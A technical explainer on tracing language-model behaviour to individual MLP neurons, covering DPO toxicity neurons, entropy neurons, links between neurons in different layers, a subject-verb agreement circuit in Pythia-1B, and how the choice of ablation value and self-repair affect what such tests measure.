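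| Neurons set to their values after DPO | GPT-2 Medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Only the 256 that point most towards toxicity | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Group 1: towards toxicity, positive activation | 0.407 | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.502 |
| Adding group 2: away from toxicity, negative | 0.216 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.307 |
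| Adding group 3: towards toxicity, negative | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.307 | 0.238 |
| Adding group 4: away from toxicity, positive | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| The model after DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

The 256 neurons that point most towards toxicity account for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction. All four groups together produce a larger reduction than DPO in two models and nearly as large a reduction in the other two. The differences between rows don't necessarily measure each group's importance, because the effect of adding a group may depend on which others are already in place.

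Patching the four groups also doesn't exactly reproduce the effects of DPO. Yang and colleagues selected neurons that write less toxicity after training and left out the many that write more, which probably explains why the patch can reduce toxicity more than DPO does. In GPT-2 Medium, a measure of how well the model reproduces Wikipedia text also fell from 0.193 to 0.170 with the patch, while with DPO it was almost unchanged at 0.195.

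A second test avoids this selection because it uses no activations from the trained model. Yang and colleagues took the 55% of neurons most closely aligned with the toxicity direction or its opposite, and changed each activation by 1% in the direction that reduces toxicity. Toxicity fell to DPO's level in Llama and below it in the other three models, though performance on the Wikipedia measure again worsened somewhat. A 1% change in one neuron would have no noticeable effect, but these changes add up because they all reduce toxicity.

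A single direction may be too simple to describe toxicity. When Yang and colleagues looked for several toxicity directions in GPT-2 Medium, most neurons pointed towards some and away from others, and the four groups were no longer clear-cut.

### What freezing the normalisation leaves out

With s held at its value in a single run, the contributions of all components add up exactly to the logit difference. But removing a neuron also changes s. In the three-neuron example, the neuron in layer 9 contributes −1.0. Removing it raises the logit difference from 2.4 to only 2.7, rather than the 3.4 expected with s fixed, because the final vector becomes (17, 8), which is longer.

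For a neuron that adds a small vector c to the final vector r, the effect on the logit difference (LD) is approximately

effect of c = (c · d)/s − LD · (c · r)/|r|²

The first term is the direct attribution. The second comes from the change in scale and is largest when c points along the final vector r and the logit difference is already large. Both terms are proportional to c, so the relative error does not disappear for neurons with small contributions, but it is small when c is nearly perpendicular to r.

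*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured this error for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 text sequences. It compared each head's attribution with the change in the logits after subtracting the head's output from the final vector and recomputing the scale. The two differed by 49% of the average effect. This error is large, but the paper measured it for heads and the logit of a single token, so the result does not show how inaccurate the attributions of neurons to a logit difference would be.

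Baroni and colleagues also fine-tuned all four sizes of GPT-2 to work with a constant in place of s. Direct attribution is exact in these models, and they predict text only slightly worse than the originals. They can stand in for GPT-2 in an analysis, though their internals are not identical to GPT-2's, only similar. Attribution patching did not become significantly more accurate in these models, which suggests that normalisation is not the main source of its error.

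### Neurons that act through the scale

Some neurons affect the output almost entirely by changing s. Suppose a fourth neuron in the example adds (0, 7). Its direct contribution is zero because the second entry of d is zero. But it changes the final vector to (12, 16), which has length 20, so the logit difference falls from 2.4 to 1.8. Every other logit difference in the model also shrinks by a quarter, which leaves the ranking of the tokens unchanged and spreads the probability more evenly.

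Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 with large output weights but little apparent effect on the logits. They named them entropy neurons, after the usual measure of how evenly probability is spread. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out how these neurons operate in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. They mean-ablated last-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small over 25,600 tokens and measured the change in the model's loss (its prediction error) twice, once with s recomputed and once with s frozen. The two measurements did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They differed substantially for six entropy neurons, and in some cases freezing s removed most of the effect.

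About a dozen of the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small's residual stream have almost no effect on the unembedding's output. Entropy neurons write nearly all of their output to these dimensions, so they can write large vectors without directly changing the logits. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, whose normalisation does not subtract the mean.

The neurons appear to reduce the loss from confident mistakes. When Stolfo and colleagues capped the activation of neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small at its average, the loss fell slightly where the model was right but rose sharply where it was confidently wrong. The neuron is especially active on repeated text, where the model can copy what came before and its predictions tend to be very confident. Holding the neuron at its earlier average in the second half of a repeated sequence cut prediction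 entropy by up to 70%.

Baroni and colleagues later confirmed that the entropy neurons are inactive in GPT-2 models without normalisation, as expected if they work through the normalisation scale. These models still predict text well, so the mechanism is useful to GPT-2 but not essential.

Someone tracing a behaviour can overlook entropy neurons or misread their role. Direct attribution gives them a score near zero. An ordinary patch detects them, but they can look like neurons that oppose the right answer, because raising their activation shrinks any positive logit difference. Repeating the patch with s frozen distinguishes entropy neurons from neurons that do oppose the right answer.

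Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. These neurons act on the logits directly, so freezing s does not hide their effect. But if the right and wrong tokens are about equally common, the neuron shifts both logits by about the same amount, and the logit difference barely changes.

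### Neurons for rare words

The route taken by neurons that affect rare words is less clear. Liu and colleagues mean-ablated each neuron in the last MLP block of several GPT-2 and Pythia models, and ranked them by the average size of the resulting change in loss on rare words. In Pythia-410M, influence fell with rank along a power law for about a tenth of the neurons, and much faster for most of the rest. The top 1.7% had more influence than the power law predicts, forming what the paper calls a plateau. Some of these neurons raise the probability of rare words and others lower it.

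Later that year, the same team revised its account in *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025), which studied models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They found the plateau again, with about 1% of the neurons, for rare tokens but not for common ones. They also changed the definition of "rare". The first study used English words from the less frequent half of the vocabulary, while the second used tokens below the 15th percentile of frequency and excluded the very rarest, which behaved inconsistently. The plateau appears under both definitions, which is mildly reassuring.

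The evidence that these neurons work as a group is weaker. The first study reports that they tend to be active together, but the correlations it lists for five models are tiny (0.004 to 0.052), and in GPT-2 Large they are no higher than for random neurons. The second study finds that the plateau neurons' activations vary along somewhat fewer dimensions than those of random neurons, which suggests modest coordination.

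Both that study and *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) conclude that the plateau neurons do not form a separate module and that no attention heads are dedicated to them. The clustering scores in *Distributed Specialization* leave some doubt about the first conclusion, because they were higher than for random neurons in all five models, though the difference was statistically significant in only one.

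The measure of influence is a bigger problem for working out what the plateau neurons do. It takes the absolute change in loss after normalisation, so it combines direct contributions with changes in scale. Neuron 2378 has its largest effect when the model has put most of its probability on the wrong token, which is often the case when a rare word comes up. Some plateau neurons may therefore be entropy neurons or token frequency neurons that are unrelated to particular rare words. Repeating the ablations with s frozen would identify the entropy neurons among them.

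## How an early neuron acts through later ones

If an early neuron raises the logit difference by activating a later one, direct attribution assigns the increase to the later neuron. To trace the effect back, a researcher has to find what activated the later neuron.

### What a later neuron reads

A neuron's pre-activation z is the value that enters its nonlinearity: the dot product of its input weights with the normalised stream, plus a bias. Because the stream is a sum of what earlier components have added, the dot product splits into one term per component. For neuron k, with s for the scale by which its layer normalises the stream,

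z_k = b_k + (1/s) · [sum over earlier neurons of n_i · (w_out,i · w_in,k) + (embedding + attention outputs) · w_in,k]

n_k = φ(z_k)

As with the final vector, the sum covers only neurons at the same token position. The formula leaves out the output biases of earlier blocks, which add the same vectors on every input. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, derive this decomposition and use it to look for each neuron's main inputs. (FFN, for feedforward network, is another name for the MLP block.)

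Each neuron's term has the same form as its direct contribution to the logit difference, with the later neuron's input weights in place of the direction d. When neuron i's activation is positive, it excites neuron k if the dot product w_out,i · w_in,k is positive and inhibits neuron k if the dot product is negative.

The terms add up exactly, but only as far as z_k. If a patch changes neuron i's activation by Δ, and s and all the other terms stay the same, then

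change in z_k = δ = Δ · (w_out,i · w_in,k) / s

change in n_k = φ(z_k + δ) − φ(z_k)

With max(0, z) as the nonlinearity, all of δ gets through if z_k is positive both before and after the patch, and none does if z_k is negative both times. The same link can therefore be decisive on one prompt and have no effect on another.

In a gated model, neuron k has two such sums, one for each set of input weights, and its activation is the product of the two after SiLU is applied to the first. An earlier neuron i can therefore affect k through two links, and the effect of removing both can differ from the sum of their separate effects. For example, if the two factors are 2 and 3 and neuron i contributes 1 to each, removing its contribution to the first lowers the product from 6 to 3, and removing its contribution to the second lowers it from 6 to 4. Removing both lowers it to 2, a loss of 4 instead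 of 3 + 2 = 5.

An earlier neuron whose own term is zero can still affect neuron k through the scale s, much as entropy neurons affect the logits.

### Why recoveries do not add up across layers

The two-neuron model is a case of this formula with s = 1. B's pre-activation is 1.5a + x − 2, so 1.5 is the dot product of A's output weights with B's input weights. On the clean prompt, B receives 3 from A, 1 from x and −2 from its bias, which gives an activation of 2.

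Patching clean activations into the corrupted run gives these results:

| Patched activations | b | Logit difference | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, with b held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 33% |
| a, with b free to respond | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| b | 2 | 2 | 67% |
| a and b | 2 | 3 | 100% |
| a and x | 2 | 3 | 100% |

Patching either neuron alone recovers 67%, and half of A's recovery passes through B. The two recoveries sum to 133%, but patching both recovers only 100%.

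The 33-point surplus is the part of B's activation that A can produce by itself. It counts once in A's recovery, because patching A also changes B, and again in B's, because B's clean value already includes A's influence.

The sum can also be too low. Patching a alone recovers 67% and patching x alone recovers nothing, so the sum is 67%, but patching both recovers 100%. Patching neurons cumulatively makes the gains add up to 100%, but each neuron's share then depends on the order. Patching A first gives A 67 points and B 33, and patching B first reverses these shares.

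The recoveries of single neurons in different layers therefore shouldn't be added. If ten neurons in ten layers each recover 10%, they may together account for the whole behaviour, or they may be ten steps of one chain that carries a tenth of it. Direct contributions can be added, apart from the effect of normalisation. In the clean run they are 1 for A and 2 for B, which sum to the full logit difference of 3, but they don't show that B depends on A.

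### Patching a single link

Path patching, which Hanna and colleagues used to study "greater than", can measure A's direct route and its route through B separately. To measure the link from A to B by denoising, a researcher would:

1. run the model on both prompts and save the activations;
2. recompute B's activation with A's clean value and everything else at its corrupted value;
3. run the corrupted prompt again with B set to the recomputed activation and A left at its corrupted value, let later components respond, and read the logits.

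In the two-neuron model, step 2 gives b = max(0, 3 + 0 − 2) = 1, so the route through B recovers 33%. The direct route recovers the other 33%.

The result again depends on the direction of the patch. In the clean run, sending B the corrupted value of a lowers b from 2 to 0, which removes 67% of the logit difference. The link looks twice as strong as in denoising because x is now present, and x can raise b only when A is active. Patching the direct route removes another 33%. In this example the two routes add up to A's total effect, but they may not in a model where both pass through a third neuron with its own threshold.

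For two MLP neurons, step 2 can be done without running the model, because the formula for z_k gives the new pre-activation. The researcher still has to decide whether to recompute s or hold it fixed. Step 3 requires a separate run for each link, and GPT-2 Small has about 620 million pairs of neurons in different layers at a single token position. Knittel and Pfister consider path patching too computationally demanding for mapping a whole model.

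It is more practical to start from a few late neurons that matter for the behaviour. The two runs give every term of z_k on both prompts, so the researcher can see which earlier neurons account for the difference in neuron k's pre-activation and path-patch only those that contribute most to it.

### Scoring links with gradients

Arora and colleagues score links with RelP, the method they had already used to score single neurons on subject–verb agreement. Instead of the gradient of the logit difference, they take the gradient of the later neuron's activation:

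link score = n_i · ∂n_k/∂n_i

They then convert this into a share of the later neuron's own score:

flow from i through k = (link score / n_k) · (score of neuron k)

The flow estimates how much of the logit difference passes from neuron i through neuron k. In the clean run of the two-neuron model, the flow through B is 2 × 1.5 = 3 from A and 1 from x. B's bias subtracts 2, leaving B a contribution of 2. A's flow can be larger than B's contribution because the method compares each activation with zero, not with its value on a corrupted prompt.

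If other MLP blocks lie between the two neurons, the ordinary backward pass includes the routes through them and gives the total effect of the earlier neuron on the later one. Stopping the gradient at those blocks leaves only the direct effect.

Arora and colleagues compared both versions with integrated gradients. They began with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, scored the links between them, and kept those with the largest flows. They dropped a neuron once it lost all its incoming or all its outgoing links. The version with stopped gradients did best, reaching a faithfulness above 80% with about 100,000 links. Arora and colleagues describe this as 10% of the candidates, but they also give a maximum of 500,000 candidate links per example, which would make it at least 20%.

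Direct scores may work better because total scores count the same influence several times. If neuron 1 acts on neuron 3 only through neuron 2, the total scores still include a link from 1 to 3, in addition to the direct links from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3.

The faithfulness figure is weaker evidence for individual links than for neurons. The paper's mean ablation replaces the activations of neurons outside the circuit, so two neurons that remain in the circuit can still influence each other even if pruning removed the link between them. The test shows that the link scores help select a good set of neurons, but not that the removed links were unimportant.

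Arora and colleagues also used the direct scores on a two-step question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 257 neurons passed their threshold, and they selected 23 whose automatically generated descriptions were especially meaningful. These formed six groups, including neurons for Dallas in layers 0 and 5, for Texas in layers 6 and 21, for naming a capital in layers 17 to 23, and for the answer "Austin" in layers 30 and 31. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model still named state capitals, but those of other states. This would be expected if the Texas neurons supply the state to later neurons that look up its capital. But they intervened on whole groups, with a multiplier chosen for each, so the results are better evidence for the groups' roles than for the links between them.

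### How many inputs a neuron needs

Knittel and Pfister studied whether neurons in general depend on a few inputs or on thousands, which a map of links for one prompt does not show. They examined every MLP neuron in four sizes of GPT-2 and in Qwen2.5-0.5B, using ordinary text rather than prompts built for a task.

They treat each entry of the attention output, before its output projection, like a neuron. It too has an activation and a fixed vector that it adds to the stream. They score each possible input i to neuron k by how much its term in z_k varies across the text:

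relevance of i to k = (w_out,i · w_in,k)² × variance of (n_i / s)

An earlier neuron scores highly if its output weights align with the later neuron's input weights and its activation varies a lot. A neuron with a large but constant activation scores zero because it only shifts the later neuron's bias. The variance of an earlier neuron's activation does not depend on the later neuron, so it has to be measured only once. Scoring a pair then takes one dot product and one multiplication.

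To test the scores, Knittel and Pfister kept a later neuron's highest-scoring inputs, along with the embeddings, and replaced all other inputs with their averages. They took s from the unmodified run and did not pass the changes on to other neurons. They compared the resulting pre-activation with the real one. One of their measures was the AUROC, the probability that a token on which the neuron is active (above 0.5) gets a higher estimated pre-activation than a token on which it is not. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

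With 5% of the inputs, the AUROC was above 0.9 in most layers, and with 10% or more it was consistently high. In the first layer even 1% was enough, because the embeddings determine most of what its neurons do. Keeping a random 25% of the inputs gave an AUROC of only about 0.7 to 0.86 in the models' middle layers. In Qwen, which has gated MLPs, this test covered only the gate.

A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small has more than 42,000 possible inputs, so 5% of them is still over 2,100. Far fewer matter on any one token, because most neurons are inactive. In an example from Knittel and Pfister, a neuron needs 10% of its inputs and 5% of those are active, which leaves about 0.5%. For the GPT-2 neuron, that would be some 210 inputs. To check that so few inputs matter on each token, they kept only the top 5% of activations in each earlier layer and set the rest to their average inactive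 value, and the results hardly changed.

They also restricted the inputs of every neuron in every layer at once, so that errors could accumulate through the model. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, stayed close to normal at moderate levels of restriction. Choosing inputs separately for each neuron worked better than keeping the same highly variable inputs for all neurons, but this advantage disappeared as they kept fewer inputs. It disappeared when they kept between 10% and 5% of inputs in GPT-2 Small and Medium, around 15% in Large and XL, and between 25% and 15% in Qwen, where the restriction applied to both factors of the gated product. Average perplexity can hide damage to a particular behaviour.

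The neuron's inputs came disproportionately from the layers just before it, though some layers supplied inputs to much of the model. Attention supplied more of the inputs in Qwen than in GPT-2.

Knittel and Pfister point out that these percentages are upper limits, since a better score might yield smaller sets. The percentages also show only that the selected inputs are sufficient. Another set might work as well, in which case none of the selected inputs would be necessary.

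The score also treats each input separately, though inputs can vary together. Suppose 100 inputs each contribute a term with a standard deviation of 0.1. The sum of these terms has a standard deviation of 1 if they vary independently and 10 if they always rise and fall together, but the relevance scores are the same in both cases.

Variance over general text can be misleading for tracing a particular behaviour. A neuron that is active on one token in 100,000 has a low variance even if it is the decisive input on the prompt being studied. The change in its term between the clean and corrupted prompts is a better guide in this case.

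### Value neurons and query neurons

For factual questions, Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, divide the important neurons by what they do. "Value neurons" raise the probability of the answer themselves, while "query neurons" help to activate value neurons. (The names have nothing to do with the query and value vectors inside an attention head.)

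They identify value neurons with a version of the logit lens, comparing the answer's log probability with and without the neuron's output added to the stream:

value score = log p(answer | stream + n_i·w_out,i) − log p(answer | stream)

For query neurons, they use the dot product of the query neuron's output with the value neuron's input weights. This is the query neuron's term in the pre-activation formula, without the division by s. They also count entries of the attention heads' internal vectors as neurons.

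They tested both scores in GPT-2 Large and Llama-7B on questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. The value neurons were in deep layers. Setting the top ten MLP value neurons to zero lowered the average probability of the right answer from 7.1% to 3.4% in GPT-2 Large and from 21.5% to 9.2% in Llama.

Larger sets had a stronger effect. Zeroing 100 MLP and 200 attention value neurons, chosen separately for each question, reduced the answer's probability by more than 99% in both models. Zeroing the top 1,000 query neurons in the shallower MLP layers reduced it by 95%, while zeroing 1,000 random neurons reduced it by about 1%. The random neurons are a weak control because many of them were probably inactive for the question. Removing 1,000 highly active neurons from early layers could damage almost any computation, so a fairer comparison would use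 equally active neurons from the same layers.

Shallow MLP neurons affect deep ones mainly through attention. Yu and Ananiadou found that attention neurons in medium-deep layers do most to activate the deep MLP value neurons, and that shallow and medium MLP neurons do most to activate those attention neurons. The shallow neurons can be at earlier token positions, such as the subject's, from which they can't directly affect an MLP neuron at the end of the prompt. This fits the causal tracing of facts in GPT-2 XL, where MLP blocks mattered at the subject and attention mattered later, at the end of the prompt.

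Query neurons are also harder to recognise from their output weights. One value neuron in layer 29 of GPT-2 Large has its highest dot products with country names such as "Chile", "Finland" and "Norway". Most query neurons had no such theme, because their output weights need to match the input weights of a later component rather than the unembedding. The vocabulary check that worked well for neuron 892 would therefore miss most of them.

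*ACE* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the DPO study, applies the same two scores to GPT-J and Qwen3-8B. It uses questions with an intermediate step, such as which country an athlete's sport comes from. It proposes that the intermediate answer, here the sport, acts through query neurons that activate the value neurons for the next step.

Their most direct evidence comes from GPT-J. Ablating the top 100 query neurons in layers 16 and 18 lowered performance by 46.2% and 61.9%, respectively. It also reduced the number of active value neurons in layers 17 to 19 from 77 to 17. This reduction shows that the later neurons respond to the loss of the earlier ones, which a drop in accuracy alone would not show, but it does not measure how much of the lost accuracy is due to that response.

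In Qwen3-8B, the layers with the most important query neurons lie just before those with the most important value neurons, or overlap with them, and their positions vary with the subject matter. The exact positions are uncertain because the paper gives layers 27 to 29 for Qwen's query neurons in one place and 25 to 27 in another. It also places GPT-J's value neurons in layers 28 to 30, though that model has only 28 layers.

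Yang and colleagues then used the scores to choose which layers to edit when changing a fact. After an edit with their method, Qwen3-8B answered 58% of multi-step questions correctly, compared with 45% when they left out the top three query layers and 35% when they left out the top two value layers. Editing both kinds of layer evidently helps, but this is not strong evidence that the model performs these steps in the chosen layers, because editing success matched causal tracing poorly in earlier work.

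### Attention heads that activate token neurons

Neo and colleagues looked for the attention heads that activate next-token neurons, each of which promotes a single token. For each neuron, they took the 20 prompts that activated it most, out of 10,000 from the Pile. They scored every earlier attention head by the dot product of its output with the neuron's input weights, and counted a head as active on a prompt if its score was more than two standard deviations above the mean.

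Some heads were active on only some of the prompts, which suggests that different heads activate the same neuron in different contexts. In GPT-2 Large, one head activates the neuron for "as" in phrases like "as early as" but not in "such as". One head activates the neuron for "number" in rankings, as in "peaked at number one", and another activates it in phrases like "account number".

Such clear cases are not typical. Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 describe when each head was active and then predict the head's activity on new prompts from that description. The average score in GPT-2 Large was 0.575, where guessing would give 0.5. GPT-4 did particularly badly with heads that respond to repeated phrases, which may account for part of the low score.

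They also set individual heads to zero. The token's probability fell more on prompts where the head was supposed to be active than on those where it wasn't, and the difference was statistically significant in all three sizes of GPT-2 tested. The drops were small, though, possibly because similar heads were also active or because later heads compensated.

This experiment tests whether the head affects the token, but not whether it does so through the neuron. The head may also raise the token's logit directly or through other neurons. Path patching could separate these possibilities by changing the head's output only where it enters the neuron's pre-activation.

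### What weight alignment cannot show

The dot product w_out,i · w_in,k is fixed after training, so it can be used to estimate a model's wiring from the weights alone. Knittel and Pfister found that in the middle layers of GPT-2 Small, Large and XL, ranking inputs by the size of this dot product worked nearly as well as using their full score. But the full score did visibly better in GPT-2 Medium and Qwen2.5-0.5B, especially when they kept few inputs.

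One neuron's output weights can align strongly with another's input weights even if the first neuron does not affect the second. *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models* (Kearney, 2023) compared the direction of every neuron's output weights with that of every neuron's input weights in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-J. For most layers, output weights aligned best with input weights in the same layer, rather than in the next few layers as expected. Neurons in the same layer run in parallel and do not receive each other's output, so these alignments cannot show one neuron affecting another.

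Many neurons' output weights aligned with their own input weights. Kearney calls a neuron that writes in the direction it reads a "preserve" neuron, because it strengthens what is already in the stream. A neuron that writes in the opposite direction is an "erase" neuron, because it removes what is there. The neurons had these effects in the few examples Kearney examined on ordinary text. Neuron 892 in GPT-2 Large, whose input and output weights both point towards " an", looks like a preserve neuron.

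Even between layers, a link's effect depends mostly on things that alignment doesn't measure. The earlier neuron may be inactive on the prompt, or equally active on both prompts. In a gated model, its activation may be negative, which turns excitation into inhibition. Other inputs may cancel its contribution or keep the later neuron far below its threshold. The later neuron may also have no effect on the two tokens being compared. In the two-neuron model, the weight from x to B is 1 in every run, but the effect of restoring x depends on a.

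## Testing a set of neurons together

Neurons that score highly one at a time still have to be tested together. Turning a ranked list into a defensible circuit takes five steps:

1. Rank the neurons on one set of prompts and take the top k, for several values of k.
2. Intervene on all k neurons in the same run. Ablate them to see how much of the behaviour depends on them, and swap their activations between two prompts to see how much of it they control.
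3. Prune the smallest set that does well. Remove the neuron whose removal changes the results least, measure again, and stop when every removal has a cost.
4. Run the same tests on random sets of equal size.
5. Run them again on prompts that played no part in the selection.

The ranking should use the absolute values of the scores, because some neurons suppress the behaviour and a signed ranking puts them last. Pruning should remove one neuron at a time, because two neurons that can each compensate for the other both look dispensable until one is removed.

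Yao and colleagues applied most of these steps to subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B, an open model with 16 layers of 8,192 MLP neurons each.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Their main prompts are sentence openings such as "The guard near the doctors", which should continue with a singular verb. Each is paired with a prompt that switches the subject between singular and plural, here "The guards near the doctors". They used 400 pairs to find the circuit and 192 different pairs to test it, with the same 16 subject nouns in both sets.

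The "agreement gap" measures behaviour. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the right verb's probability to the wrong verb's, averaged over the prompts, which equals the average logit difference. The gap is 3.48 on the test pairs and −3.48 when the same two verbs are compared on the partner sentences.

necessity = (gap − gap with the set mean-ablated) / gap

sufficiency = (gap − gap with the set swapped) / (gap − partner's gap)

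Necessity is 100% if ablating the set leaves the model with no preference between the verbs. Sufficiency is 100% if giving the set its activations from the partner sentence shifts the model's preference between the verbs as much as changing the noun would. Sufficiency is calculated with the same recovery formula as before, treating the sentence that receives the activations as the corrupted prompt. Faithfulness, the measure used for the circuits in Llama, is calculated with everything outside the circuit ablated. In the sufficiency test, the rest of the model still runs on the original noun, so the set's effect on the verb has to outweigh the effect of the rest of the model.

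The two percentages are not fully independent. If the set's effect on the gap is linear and its average activation is midway between its singular and plural values, ablation moves the gap half as far as a swap does. The formula for necessity also divides by a number half as large, so the two percentages are equal. Similar percentages therefore mainly show that the set's effect is roughly linear.

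### Building the agreement circuit

Before choosing neurons, Yao and colleagues tested every attention head and found that one, head 7 in layer 13, carries most of the information about number to the last token. They built the circuit around this head, which determined its scope, meaning the components from which they could choose. The scope consists of the MLP blocks of layers 1 to 12 at the subject, the head itself, and the MLP blocks of layers 14 and 15 at the last token. (Layers count from 0. Pythia runs the attention and MLP blocks of a layer in parallel, so layer 13's MLP block neither feeds this head nor receives its output.)

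They explain most of what they left out. Mean-ablating the MLP block of layer 0 at the subject raised the model's prediction error on the right verb by 0.82, while ablating that of layer 5 left it almost unchanged. They took this to mean that layer 0 may construct the information about grammatical number, which the circuit then transports. At the two occurrences of "the", no neuron had a RelP score above about 0.03, compared with 0.40 at the subject and 0.69 at the last token. Removing the subject's attention to itself lowered the gap only from 3.48 to 3.43.

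Leaving out the preposition is harder to justify. Its highest neuron score is 0.24, and swapping what the head reads there has about half the effect of swapping what it reads at the subject. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that neurons at the preposition and a second head in layer 15 carry agreement information. They present the circuit as only one route through the model.

The researchers took most of the candidate neurons from the RelP ranking and added a few by hand because a separate method, which learns a direction for number in the residual stream, had picked them out. This gave 21 candidates. Three rounds of pruning on the training pairs left 18 neurons and the head. The researchers acknowledge that the procedure involved several judgement calls and that a smaller or better circuit may exist. All 18 neurons are in the top 35 by both RelP and integrated gradients, so an automatic ranking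 would have found them, but it would not have shown which of the 35 to keep.

Ten of the neurons are at the subject, before the head, and respond to plural nouns. For instance, neuron 3793 in layer 5 has an average activation of 3.31 on plural nouns, −0.10 on singular nouns and −0.11 on other words. These neurons therefore mark a singular subject only by being inactive.

The other eight are at the last token, after the head. Three promote the right verb. One of these is active after plural subjects and raises the logits of "are", "were" and "have", and the other two are active after singular subjects. The remaining five favour the wrong verb, and mean-ablating all five raised the gap by 24.7%. Yao and colleagues kept these five because they wanted to represent the model's mechanism, including the parts that work against the correct answer.

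### How much the neurons add

The results on the test pairs were:

| Components | Gap when ablated | Necessity | Gap when swapped | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The head alone | 1.15 | 67% | −1.25 | 68% |
| The circuit (the head and 18 neurons) | 0.76 | 78% | −2.29 | 83% |
| The whole scope | 0.58 | 83% | −2.64 | 88% |

The circuit has about one in 6,000 of the scope's neurons but comes within five points of the scope on both measures. This comparison overstates the neurons' contribution, because the head alone reaches 67% and 68%.

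The joint test is also a poor test of the ten neurons at the subject. It sets the head's output directly, which overwrites whatever these neurons sent through it, so they can affect the result only by other routes, such as the second head in layer 15. In a separate experiment that patched only neurons at the subject, Yao and colleagues estimated that the 31 highest-ranked ones were needed to reach 50% on both measures. The circuit's ten would probably not reach 50% by themselves.

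Larger sets do better. The 1,024 highest-ranked neurons from all positions, together with the relevant heads, reached 98% necessity and 99% sufficiency. The small circuit is easier to understand, but it leaves out neurons that affect agreement.

### Random sets

Yao and colleagues do not compare their circuit with random sets of 18 neurons. Their closest control is the reverse test, in which they kept the 18 neurons' activations and replaced those of every other neuron in the scope with activations from another sentence. The gap was 3.68 when the two sentences' subjects had the same grammatical number and 3.54 when they did not. This small difference suggests that the other neurons carry little information about number. However, the head is the main route for information from the subject, so the result would be weaker evidence if the head's output was held fixed during the test. Yao and colleagues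 do not specify whether it was.

Eighteen neurons drawn at random from the scope's 114,688 would almost certainly have no effect, so outperforming them would prove little. A stricter control would use equally active neurons from the same layers and positions. Six of the ten neurons at the subject respond more selectively to plural nouns than any other neuron in their layer, so an even stricter control for those ten could use the next most selective neurons. This would test whether choosing neurons by their effect is any better than choosing them by what activates them.

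Random controls matter more as sets grow, because ablating enough of a model will damage any behaviour. They also provide a baseline for judging a circuit's score. On the benchmark of attention heads and MLP blocks, the faithfulness of RelP's circuits in Llama 3.1 was off by 0.08 on average, compared with the 0.74 that Arora and colleagues list for random circuits.

### The choice of ablation value

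Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, measured how much damage random ablation does and how far it depends on the replacement value. They ablated randomly chosen entries of the attention heads' internal vectors in four models. Mistral 7B normally predicts the next token correctly 60% of the time. With half of these entries ablated, the results were:

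| Replacement value | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The entry's most common value | 51% |
| Its mean | 50% |
| Zero | 48% |
| Its value on unrelated text | 18–27% |

The unrelated text in the last row is random characters, random tokens or text generated by a model. Resampling from it is harsher than resampling from a similar prompt, as most circuit studies do. No replacement value did the least damage in every case. When 90% of the entries were ablated in RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, replacing them with zero did slightly less damage than using the mean and clearly less than using the most common value.

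They avoided MLP neurons because the nonlinearity makes their activations lopsided, so zero and the mean activation may differ more for MLP neurons than they do here. Either way, measured necessity reflects both the lost information and the disruption caused by unusual activations. Ablating a random set of neurons in the same way gives an estimate of the disruption.

For neuron 3793, one of the plural neurons in the agreement circuit, the choice of ablation affects singular and plural sentences differently. Mean ablation over a balanced set of sentences would set its activation to about 1.6, which fits neither a singular nor a plural noun. Zero is close to its singular value, so zero ablation would hardly affect singular sentences but would make plural ones look singular to later layers. Resampling from a random sentence would leave the grammatical number unchanged about half the time and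 reverse it the other half. All three methods could give a similar necessity when averaged over the test pairs, so it helps to look at singular and plural sentences separately.

Zero ablation can make a useful component look harmful. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) zero-ablated an attention head in the last layer of Pythia-160M. At some positions where the head had been raising the correct token's logit, zeroing its output raised that logit further. The final vector was shorter without the head's output, so normalisation scaled up the rest. Rushing and Nanda advise against zero ablation and suggest holding the normalisation scale fixed.

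### Later layers compensate

Removing a component can have less effect than its direct contribution would suggest. This is called self-repair, and normalisation is one of several causes. Tests that remove components therefore tend to understate how necessary those components are.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. They compared each later layer's direct contribution to the top token's logit before and after the ablation. When they removed an attention layer in the middle of the model, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the lost logit.

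"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" reports two kinds of change after an attention layer is removed. A later attention layer contributes more than it did before, which the paper calls the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top token's logit, lower it less once the attention layer that promoted the token is gone. Earlier researchers had suspected that this self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network, but the model in this study was trained without it.

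Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text in several model families, including Pythia-1B, the model in the agreement study. They define it as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution

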